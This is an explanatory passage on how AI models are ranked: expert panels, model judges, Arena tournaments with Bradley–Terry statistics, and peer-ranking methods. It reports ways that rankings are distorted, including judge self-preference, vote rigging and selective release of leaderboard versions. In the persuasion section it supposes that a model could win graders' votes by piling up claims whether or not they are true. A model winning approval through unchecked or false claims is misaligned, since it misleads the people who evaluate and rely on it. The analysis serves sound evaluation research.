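Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other didn't. Tossing a coin would give 50%. If every task had one better deliverable, there were no ties, and the graders made independent mistakes at the same rate, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. This reading is optimistic because some of the disagreement is probably about taste, which more graders can't resolve. Agreement was lower for the more capable models, whose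 work was harder to tell apart from a professional's.

Scores have risen considerably since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Win-or-tie rates can come from professionals or from an automated grader, and only those from professionals are directly comparable with the 47.6%.

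The gaps between the top scores are small, regardless of who the graders were. On 220 tasks, the standard error of a score near 85% can be as high as 2.4 points. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5, although it did better on both mathematics tests in OpenAI's table.

The measure also has a ceiling, because a model that always ties with the human professional scores 100%, the same as one that always wins. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models, so that the comparison stays difficult.

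### The same tasks with model judges

Several results that carry the GDPval name come from model judges. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader based on GPT-5 and gave it a rubric as well as the two deliverables. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, which is consistent with self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

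The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the same 220 tasks. It rates models by comparing their deliverables with each other. The first version of GDPval-AA used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Version 2.1 uses a panel of judges, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

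These ratings are not the opinions of professionals, though they are easy to mistake for them. TechCentral (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 121 points on GDPval-AA after "blind pairwise comparison". The same article explains that Artificial Analysis shows users pairs of anonymous outputs and asks which is better, so a reader could reasonably conclude that people had judged the office work too.

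Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on its overall index but scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA. Astra took 24 turns per task, and Sol took 45. Astra's work may have been less thorough, or the judges may have rewarded length. Professionals would have to grade the same deliverables to settle this.

Model judges that agree with each other may still disagree with professionals. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' work on GDPval tasks with the experts' work. In a check with two other small models, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable to the professionals' 71% because the two studies measure agreement differently.

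### Authors judge answers to their own questions

GDPval tasks have a clear request and a familiar kind of result. Research is harder to grade because only a few people may know enough about a question to recognize a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, addressed this by asking researchers to judge AI-written answers to questions they had just spent months working on.

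They used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers behind the papers wrote out the research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments, to write a paper on each topic. It couldn't look up the original findings because they weren't public.

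The original authors graded the two papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The model had done all the engineering, but it had dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In one paper, it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap". The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

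This is better evidence than ordinary peer review could provide. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. Reviewers often have only a few hours and may not specialize in the paper's subject.

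The authors knew, however, that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. That could matter for a borderline paper, but probably not for these two. A bigger limitation for ranking is that the study doesn't show which model is the better researcher, only that neither model's work was good enough for a top conference. To find out, the same authors would have to grade papers by several models without knowing which model wrote each one, and each paper takes days to grade.

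### One answer, marks of 1, 7 and 8

Experts who know the subject equally well can still disagree about what a good answer is. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners mark the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Five candidates wrote the essays, and the examiners didn't know that one of them was a language model. The three main model judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, marked the same essays. The examiners and the model judges all had the question, the official marking rules and the official answer.

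The average squared difference between two examiners' marks for the same essay was 5.97, and between any two of their marks, regardless of essay, it was 9.31. Alpha was therefore 1 − 5.97/9.31, or 0.36, for the examiners, compared with 0.77 for the three model judges. Three essays on the same question accounted for 72% of the examiners' squared disagreement. Without those essays, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the model judges.

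| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7, 5.5, 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |

In each case, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law the conclusion depended on. The rules allow 0 to 1 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which category applies when a decisive citation is missing. None of the examiners had overlooked anything, but A treated the omission as fatal, while B and C saw it as a gap in otherwise sound reasoning.

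The average of 5.3 for the first essay falls in the band for "acceptable" reasoning, which no examiner chose. The essay deserves about 1 under one standard and about 7.5 under the other, but the average makes this look like noise around a moderate mark. The average is also close to the model judges' marks, so someone who compared only averages would conclude that the models agreed with the examiners, when they matched neither group of examiners.

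Averaging can also decide a ranking without anyone noticing. Suppose model X writes the first essay. Model Y's essay cites every section but argues less well, and all three examiners give it a 6. Y wins 6 to 5.3 on average. Y wins 6 to 1 under A's standard, but X wins 7.5 to 6 under the standard of B and C. If the organizer had recruited another examiner like B instead of A, X would have come first. A larger panel would show how common each standard is among examiners, but not which one to use.

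Model judges don't reveal the dispute either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried 26 of them, and 22 gave the disputed essays average marks close to B's and C's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A's position, and it gave one of the three essays a 5.5. An evaluator who picks the judge that agrees most with the panel will tend to pass over one that applies the minority's standard. Dropping disputed answers, as Krumdick and colleagues did with 14% of theirs, also removes the minority's view.

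### Limited expertise and cost

The authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could reject the papers because they understood the questions better than the models did. Once a model understands a question better than any available expert, the experts have the same limits as any other judge weaker than the model. A majority vote won't help if the panel's members all learned the same mistaken belief.

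Cost limits panels well before that point. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average. If every comparison took a separate hour, grading one model would take about 2,000 hours and cost roughly $83,000 at the wages the study uses to value the 220 tasks, about $42 an hour. A model judge in K-Bench cost about 21 cents per assessment.

Expert panels cost the most when two models are close in quality, because more comparisons are needed to tell them apart. If experts preferred one model's work 52% of the time, the evaluator would need about 2,500 independent comparisons for that lead to be twice its standard error. Asking more people about the same 220 tasks only partly makes up for a lack of new tasks, because those 220 may suit one model better. A newer model may also replace both before the results are ready.

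### When the persuasive answer wins

An expert who can't check every claim may accept a persuasive answer that is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people changed their opinions on UK policy after a text conversation with a model or a person. The models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had helped choose the topics.

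Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that the speaker had lied or made things up. A model could therefore gain votes from human graders by making more claims in its answers, whether or not they were true.

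These were online survey participants giving their opinions, so the result may not carry over to experts checking an answer. Expertise might protect graders somewhat. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is modest, but a professional grader probably knows far more about the subject than either group.

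Persuasiveness distorts a ranking only if one model is more persuasive than its rival, and top models differ in presentation. On another Artificial Analysis benchmark, which covers long office projects, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on analytical quality but lost to it on presentation. A grader asked for a single verdict may give presentation more weight than the evaluator wants. Scoring the two separately would at least show where a model's lead comes from.

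Limiting the length of answers may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human message length and writing speed, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The same limit would be harder to apply to a nine-hour task, where a longer answer may contain more useful work.

### What time, tools and shared work can fix

Experts can spend more than an hour on an answer and divide the work among themselves. For example, a lawyer can check the contract while an accountant checks the figures, or several mathematicians can each check part of a long proof. Dividing the work helps when an answer is too broad for one person. It doesn't help with a step that nobody on the panel understands, and it may let through a mistake in how the parts fit together. The same person should mark a given part for every model, so that a strict grader doesn't lower only some models' scores.

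Experts can check more with tools, for example by running code, looking up sources or asking a model to find flaws. In the research case studies, AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human authors later raised, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. An expert could use such a list and decide which flaws matter. However, the AI self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and because all the papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models recognized quality or rejected everything. A tool related to one of the evaluated models could also bring back the favouritism that the panel was meant to avoid.

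More time should make experts harder to mislead, because they can check claims one by one. Waiting alone is less certain to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The persuasion had faded, but that doesn't mean people had worked out what was true, and few evaluators can wait that long for a verdict.

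This makes panels slower and more expensive, so they are better suited to a few decisive cases than to a full ranking. Their verdicts can also serve as the true labels for correcting a cheaper judge's scores.

More time would not resolve the dispute in the Thai exam, because the examiners already agreed on the facts. Adjudication can settle it if the organizer writes a rule for the missing citation before anyone knows which model the rule would favour, then has every affected answer marked again. If there is no good reason to prefer one rule, the organizer can publish a ranking under each, and a model that comes first under both is ahead whichever examiner was right.

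## Pairwise tournaments

Telling two close models apart takes thousands of comparisons, more than most expert panels can make. A tournament can collect them from the public by showing people two answers at a time and asking which is better. Voters only compare the two answers, so the tournament needs no reference stronger than the models being ranked. The scale also has no ceiling, because a better model can always win more often. But the top models beat each other only slightly more than half the time, so a few odd votes or a developer's choice of which version to enter can decide first place. The votes also measure which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer incorrect ones.

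The best-known tournament is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). The data company Scale AI runs a similar ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Methodology*.

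### From pairs to a ranking

Counting wins isn't enough, because a model that wins 60% of the time against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, deals with this by assuming that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. This works if each model has a strength π and

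odds that A beats B = π(A) / π(B)

because B's strength cancels when the two odds are multiplied. As a probability, this is

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Elo points, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a more convenient scale. A model's rating R is 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant, so

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A model that leads by 400 points is favored 10 to 1 to win. Only differences between ratings matter, so the organizer can add any constant to all of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side.

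In this example, three models have each met 100 times:

| Pair | Actual result | Win rate after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60 | 60.3% |
| B against C | B wins 60 | 60.3% |
| A against C | A wins 70 | 69.7% |

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual results most likely. With those strengths, each AI model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 130 for A, 100 for B and 70 for C. If B's rating is set at 1,000, A gets 1,072 and C gets 928. Even if A and C had never been compared, the other two results would have predicted that A beats C 69.2% of the time, since multiplying their odds (1.5 × 1.5) gives 2.25 to 1.

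Some automatic benchmarks save work by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, but the choice of opponent can change the ranking. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A full tournament avoids this dependence on one opponent but takes more comparisons. Xu and colleagues got nearly the same ranking with fewer comparisons by matching each new model with opponents close to its estimated level, about five on a 20-model leaderboard instead of 19.

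### Telling first place from second

A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the comparisons that have a winner. In n comparisons, the share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. For a 51.4% share to differ from a coin toss at the 95% level, it has to be 1.96 standard errors above 50%, so

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0144)² ≈ 4,600

Even then, the evaluator has only about a 50% chance of detecting the lead, because the observed share will fall below 51.4% about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 9,500 comparisons.

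The table applies the first formula to Arena's text leaderboard. TechCentral reported the July scores, and the last row uses Arena's separate ranking for prompts about software and IT.

| Leader and rival | Lead in points | Expected win rate | Direct comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026: Claude Fable 5 (1,509), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (1,486) | 23 | 53.3% | 880 |
| November 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527), Meta's Muse Wonder (1,512) | 15 | 52.2% | 2,100 |
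| November 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527), Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) | 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| November 2026, software prompts: first (1,549), second (1,548) | 1 | 50.1% | 460,000 |

Two particular models rarely meet this often. If Arena's 9.2 million votes were spread evenly over every possible pair of its 427 models, each pair would have about 100. Most of the evidence about the top two therefore comes from their results against other models. When those opponents are similar in strength and have well-established ratings, the 95% margin on a model's own rating is roughly

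margin = 680 / √(number of votes)

This roughly matches the intervals in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026), a March snapshot of the leaderboard. GPT-5.4 had 4,965 votes and a margin of 9 points, compared with 10 from the formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 103,000 votes and a margin of 3, compared with 2 from the formula.

The gap between two models has a larger margin than either model's score. If each score has a margin of 9 points, the gap has a margin of about 13. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon would each need about 19,000 votes to resolve Carbon's 7-point lead. New models often have far fewer. The policy that LMArena (2025) published under its old name required at least 1,000 votes before a model was listed, though LMArena usually collected more. A model with 1,000 votes has a margin of about 22 points, and the top ten in November spanned 26.

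Arena directs more votes to models with high or uncertain scores, which helps rank the strongest models. It then gives less weight to pairs that meet often, so that a model's score doesn't depend on how often it met a particular opponent. More votes will eventually reveal even a small lead, but they can't correct for a preference that most voters share.

### What the voters reward

An Arena score measures how often the site's visitors prefer a model's answers to the prompts they happen to send. A harder mix of prompts could produce a different ranking. In 2025, Arena created a category for the most demanding expert questions, and according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), only 5.5% of prompts qualified. Every top model can probably answer many of the others well, which leaves voters to choose based on tone, length or formatting.

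An organizer can estimate the effect of style and remove it. With length as an example, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

ln(odds that A beats B) = ln π(A) − ln π(B) + γ × (difference in length)

Models A and B meet on many prompts, with A's answer longer on some and B's on others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, γ is positive, and the fit attributes that part of A's success to length instead of strength. If two models were equally strong, a length effect of 0.1 on this scale would give the one with longer answers a win rate of 52.5%. Without the correction, it would appear to lead by 17 points, more than Google's November lead over Meta.

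Response length can strongly affect rankings. In Xu and colleagues' data, correcting AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a model judge, for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%. Part of that increase is expected, because they used a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that was itself corrected for style.

Correcting a leaderboard for style may remove credit for useful information that made an answer longer. The correction also covers only features that someone has measured, so a confident tone or flattery can still win votes. The right adjustment can differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena stopped correcting its search leaderboard for style by default after finding that style affected votes differently there.

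Arena has found other biases in its voters. In 2026, it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through the conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier replies. The second bias resembles the family bias of model judges. Arena now estimates and removes both effects, as it does the effect of style. It also filters out repeated prompts, conversations in which the user tried to find out a model's name, and votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

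None of this checks whether the preferred answer was correct. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people often miss inaccurate claims, and Arena voters usually don't have the answers to the questions they ask. Developers can also build a model to suit the voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was customized for human preference. Arena then added the publicly released version.

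### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the whole ranking. The refit confirmed every change they report, but in some cases a smaller set of votes might have been enough.

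| Source of the votes | Voters | Total votes | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
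| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In those votes, one of the two versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote affects the scores more when its result is less expected. If a model expected to win 95% of the time loses, its score drops nearly twice as much as it would after a loss to an equal.

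One upset moves the score of a model with 5,000 votes by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so two votes can change first place only if the leaders are within a fraction of a point of each other, which a careful reader would already call a tie. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, whose results don't depend on voters' opinions, was also enough to change the top team. More worryingly, Huang and colleagues also found cases in which Arena's confidence intervals supported a single leader, but removing a small share of the votes meant it no longer held first place alone.

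They suggest that MT-Bench's rankings were more stable because it used expert voters and carefully chosen questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench had only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also make the rankings more stable. Their results show that rankings change more easily when the scores are closer. Better voters would help only if they preferred one of the top models more consistently.

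Adding votes can do more damage than removing them, because someone can do it on purpose. Min and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, showed that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's rankings. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can often recognize a model from its answers.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

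A developer can also influence the ranking by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. Developers could test unreleased versions under code names, see the scores, and decide which version to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

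When a developer picks the version of a model with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some random error, and the developer tends to pick a version whose error was in its favor. If the scores have a standard error of σ, the highest of two is on average 0.56σ too high, the highest of ten 1.54σ, and the highest of 27 about 2σ. With 1,000 votes per version, σ is about 11 points, so a developer with 27 equal versions would gain about 22 points on average, which is almost as large as Anthropic's lead over Google in July 2026.

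Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is well within the noise. But a developer who is allowed to publish only the better score benefits from this noise.

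Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059. That difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so voters may really have preferred one version.

The dispute is mostly about how large the gain is and how long it lasts. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains than their experiment could show, and Arena objected that these depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary between versions. Arena estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above gives a reasonably close 14 points.

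Arena also pointed out that the gain shrinks as new people vote on the published model, because their votes played no part in the selection. If a score starts 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, 4,000 new votes reduce the error to about four points. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the scores of models it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct well for luck in the selection, provided that readers wait for them before announcing a new leader.

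A developer that tests 27 versions can publish the one that Arena's voters like most, and fresh votes won't remove any real advantage that version has with them. A rival that enters one version has had no such chance to adapt, so its model could be stronger on difficult work and still rank lower. Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is a benefit of testing. This is true for a company whose customers resemble Arena's voters, but choosing versions this way makes it harder to find the most capable model.

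Singh and colleagues also argue that access to Arena's data helps developers adapt to it. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and is judged by a model, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters. The objection to the size of the effect is fair, but training on the prompts people send would probably help with human voters too.

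Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its main product. Arena says any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Under its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can no longer stop the test of a public model once it has begun or withhold the model's score, but they can still test unreleased models privately.

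### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle. Cycles can arise when voters or judges weigh several qualities. A may be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C more thorough than A, with each advantage large enough to decide that pair.

Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in the verdicts of two model judges on sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo produced a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced one on 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles therefore probably came from poor judging. On over 96% of prompts, at least one of its verdicts depended on which answer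 came first.

Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles, and a checklist helped only slightly. *ELSPR* (2025) instead tries to remove cycles from the data used to train judges.

When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts and showed each pair in both orders, they found no cycles between whole models, but milder inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of those comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. That difference is equivalent to 33 Elo points, which is more than the top model's lead on Arena in July 2026, so the choice of opponents can matter at the top of a ranking even without a cycle.

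A single score can hide a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 wins to 40, every model has 100 wins and the same rating. The ranking then shows a three-way tie, although every pair has a clear winner.

The result can also change when someone enters another model. Suppose the developer of B adds a near-copy of it, which ties with B and has the same results against A and C. A now has two opponents it tends to beat and only one it tends to lose to, so it moves 17 points ahead of B, even though A, B and C haven't changed. If the results had fitted a single scale, adding the copy would have made no difference. Real inconsistencies are usually much milder, but developers do enter several related models, and the leads between models are small.

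Voting theory offers rankings that use the result of each pair more directly. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head, but it may not have the highest Bradley–Terry score. Suppose A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 80 to 20. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest score, about 51 points above A, because it has the most wins overall. B's lead comes from beating the weakest model more heavily, which isn't necessarily what an evaluator means by "strongest".

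A cycle at the top leaves no Condorcet winner. One option is to rank as joint first the smallest set of models that each beat every model outside the set. Another is ranked pairs, which accepts results from most to least decisive and ignores any that would complete a cycle. If A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45, ranked pairs accepts the first two results and ignores the third, giving the order A, B, C. A Bradley–Terry fit also puts A first, but it ranks C above B even though B won their direct comparisons.

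These methods need far more votes between the top models, because the weaker model in a pair may still be ahead after only 100 comparisons. If every pair in a top ten were split 52 to 48, resolving all 45 pairs would take about 108,000 direct comparisons. A platform that collects millions of votes could probably gather that many, at least for models that stay available long enough. A Bradley–Terry score remains the better summary when data are scarce, but publishing the direct results alongside it would show whether the leader beats its closest rivals.

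### Games with fixed rules

On Kaggle's Game Arena, language models play games such as chess against each other. The rules determine the winner, so the contest needs no voters or judges, and a model can't win by giving a persuasive explanation. This works even when the models play better than anyone watching, because recognizing checkmate takes far less skill than achieving it.

The same statistics apply, so a 10-point lead would take about 4,600 games to establish if there were no draws, but the organizer can run as many games as the computing budget allows. Each model should play both colours against each opponent, since White has an advantage, and games should start from varied positions so that the models don't repeat the same game. The organizer also has to decide what happens when a model makes an illegal move. If the model loses the game for it, the result partly measures how well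 the model keeps track of the board.

Cycles occur in games too, because a style of play can work well against some opponents and badly against others. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) suggest that cycles are most common among middling players and become rarer towards the top. This is encouraging for ranking the best players of a game, but a language model can be among the strongest overall and still be far from the best possible chess player.

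The main limitation is that a game tests a narrow skill. Specialized chess programs easily beat the best human players but can't summarize a document or plan an experiment. A language model may win because its developer trained it on more chess. Adding games that require bluffing or negotiation would broaden the test, but the organizer would have to decide how much each game counts, and that choice could change which model ranks first.

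## Models ranking one another without an answer key

The models in a tournament can also be the voters. The evaluator infers the ranking from all the models' verdicts or answers, without having to trust any single judge. Four such methods have recovered roughly correct rankings without true labels. But they all treat agreement between models as a sign of quality, so they can rank the strongest model last when it is right and the others share a mistake.

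In *PRD* (2023), models compare one another's answers in pairs, and the resulting scores determine how much each model's judgments count. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

### Finding the worst of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that an expert and a knowledgeable person can both recognize a novice. Its method takes three models at a time and has each one judge the other two. A model that both of the others vote against is ranked the worst of the three.

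A judge in this method can be just a set of answers. In the paper's example, models X, Y and Z answer five questions and get four, three and two right. X and Z give the same answer to two questions, Y and Z to only one, and X and Y agree more often than either of those pairs. Each model votes against the one it agrees with less, so X and Y vote against Z, and Z votes against Y. The evaluator identifies Z as the worst model, by two votes to one, without knowing any of the right answers. For longer texts, such as summaries, the evaluator can measure agreement by how much the wording overlaps.

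If a, b and c are the accuracies of the three models from best to worst, the vote is certain to pick the worst one when

c < a + b − 1 − m

where m is the largest share of questions on which two of the models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the better two are right on 90% and 85% of the questions. They must both be right on at least 75%, so they agree at least that often. If the third is right on 60% and shares wrong answers with either of them on at most 10%, it agrees with each of them at most 70% of the time, and both vote against it.

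Top models are usually too close in accuracy for this guarantee to apply. Three models with accuracies of 95%, 94% and 92% don't meet the condition even if they never share a wrong answer, because the best two are only certain to agree on 89% of the questions. The vote may still be right, but it is least reliable on questions with few possible answers, where two wrong answers often match. In simulations with few options, Dhurandhar and colleagues recovered the true ranking very poorly.

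### Why the votes can't order the best two

Even if every vote is right, the votes don't show which of the best two models is better. Suppose the true order of five models, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. Every group of three includes at least one model weaker than both A and B, so neither A nor B is ever voted the worst. If they swapped places in the true order, all ten votes would come out the same.

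Dhurandhar and colleagues offer two procedures, which handle this differently. The greedy procedure starts with any three models, drops the worst, adds another, and repeats this until two are left. It picks one of these at random as the best model overall. It then does the same with the dropped models to find the next pair, and the model in first place judges which of that pair is better. If every vote is correct, the final ranking is too, except that the top two have a 50% chance of being in the wrong order.

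For every pair of models, the full procedure has all the other models choose between the two. Each verdict counts in proportion to the judge's reputation, which is the share of rivals that the judge itself beats. All reputations start equal, and the procedure recalculates them until they stop changing. This does put A and B in order, but they can't judge their own comparison, so the top of the ranking depends entirely on the weaker judges C, D and E. These judges favour whichever of the two agrees with them more. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove nothing about this procedure and leave its analysis to future work.

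They tested both procedures on news summaries by models from a pool of 40, and based the true ranking on how much each model's summaries overlapped with reference summaries. With 3,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the full procedure scored 0.889 and the greedy one 0.885 on a measure of rank agreement where 1 is perfect. Using the most common wording across all models as an answer key scored 0.805.

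The results were much worse at the top of the ranking. In a test with ten models, the average precision for the top three places was 0.20 out of 1 for the full procedure and 0.30 for the greedy one. Prometheus-2, a model trained to be a judge, also scored 0.20. The "true" top three were determined by overlap with a reference summary, which is a crude measure of quality, so they may not have been the best three models.

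### Learning how far to trust each judge

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, keep the pairwise comparisons of a tournament but let the judges differ in reliability. They add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j))))

Here s is a model's strength and γ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in strength. If one model is one unit stronger than another, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with a sensitivity of 0.1 prefers it only 52.5% of the time. The judges can be the models under evaluation, but they don't have to be.

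The method of comparing solutions to easy problems also estimates a judge's sensitivity, using older models whose abilities are already known. Xu, Tan and colleagues have no such models, so they search for the model strengths and judge sensitivities that together make all the observed verdicts most likely. A judge gets a high sensitivity if its verdicts fit the whole panel's ranking, and those verdicts then have more influence on the estimated strengths. If its verdicts look random, its sensitivity is near zero and it has almost no influence.

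Several sets of numbers would fit the same verdicts equally well. Adding a constant to every strength changes nothing, and neither does doubling every strength while halving every sensitivity. The framework therefore requires the strengths, and the logarithms of the sensitivities, to each add up to zero. For a unique answer, at least two models must also differ in strength, since otherwise even a good judge would look random. The theory also assumes that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair.

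The framework also assumes that all sensitivities are positive, which means that every judge tends to prefer the stronger model. The ranking depends on this assumption because the verdicts alone can't show whether the panel prefers better or worse answers. Changing the sign of every strength and every sensitivity would reverse the ranking but leave the predicted verdicts the same.

When this assumption holds, modeling the differences between judges gives more reliable confidence intervals. In simulations, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The judge-aware model's intervals still contained the true strengths close to 95% of the time.

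Xu, Tan and colleagues also had ten model judges compare answers by 20 models from early Chatbot Arena data. The rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes was 0.970 when all judges counted equally and 0.996 with the judge-aware model. The judge-aware model also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which they present as a correction. But GPT-4's estimated strength was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with a margin of about 0.21, so the two were tied. For a judge of average sensitivity, the difference is worth about half an Elo point.

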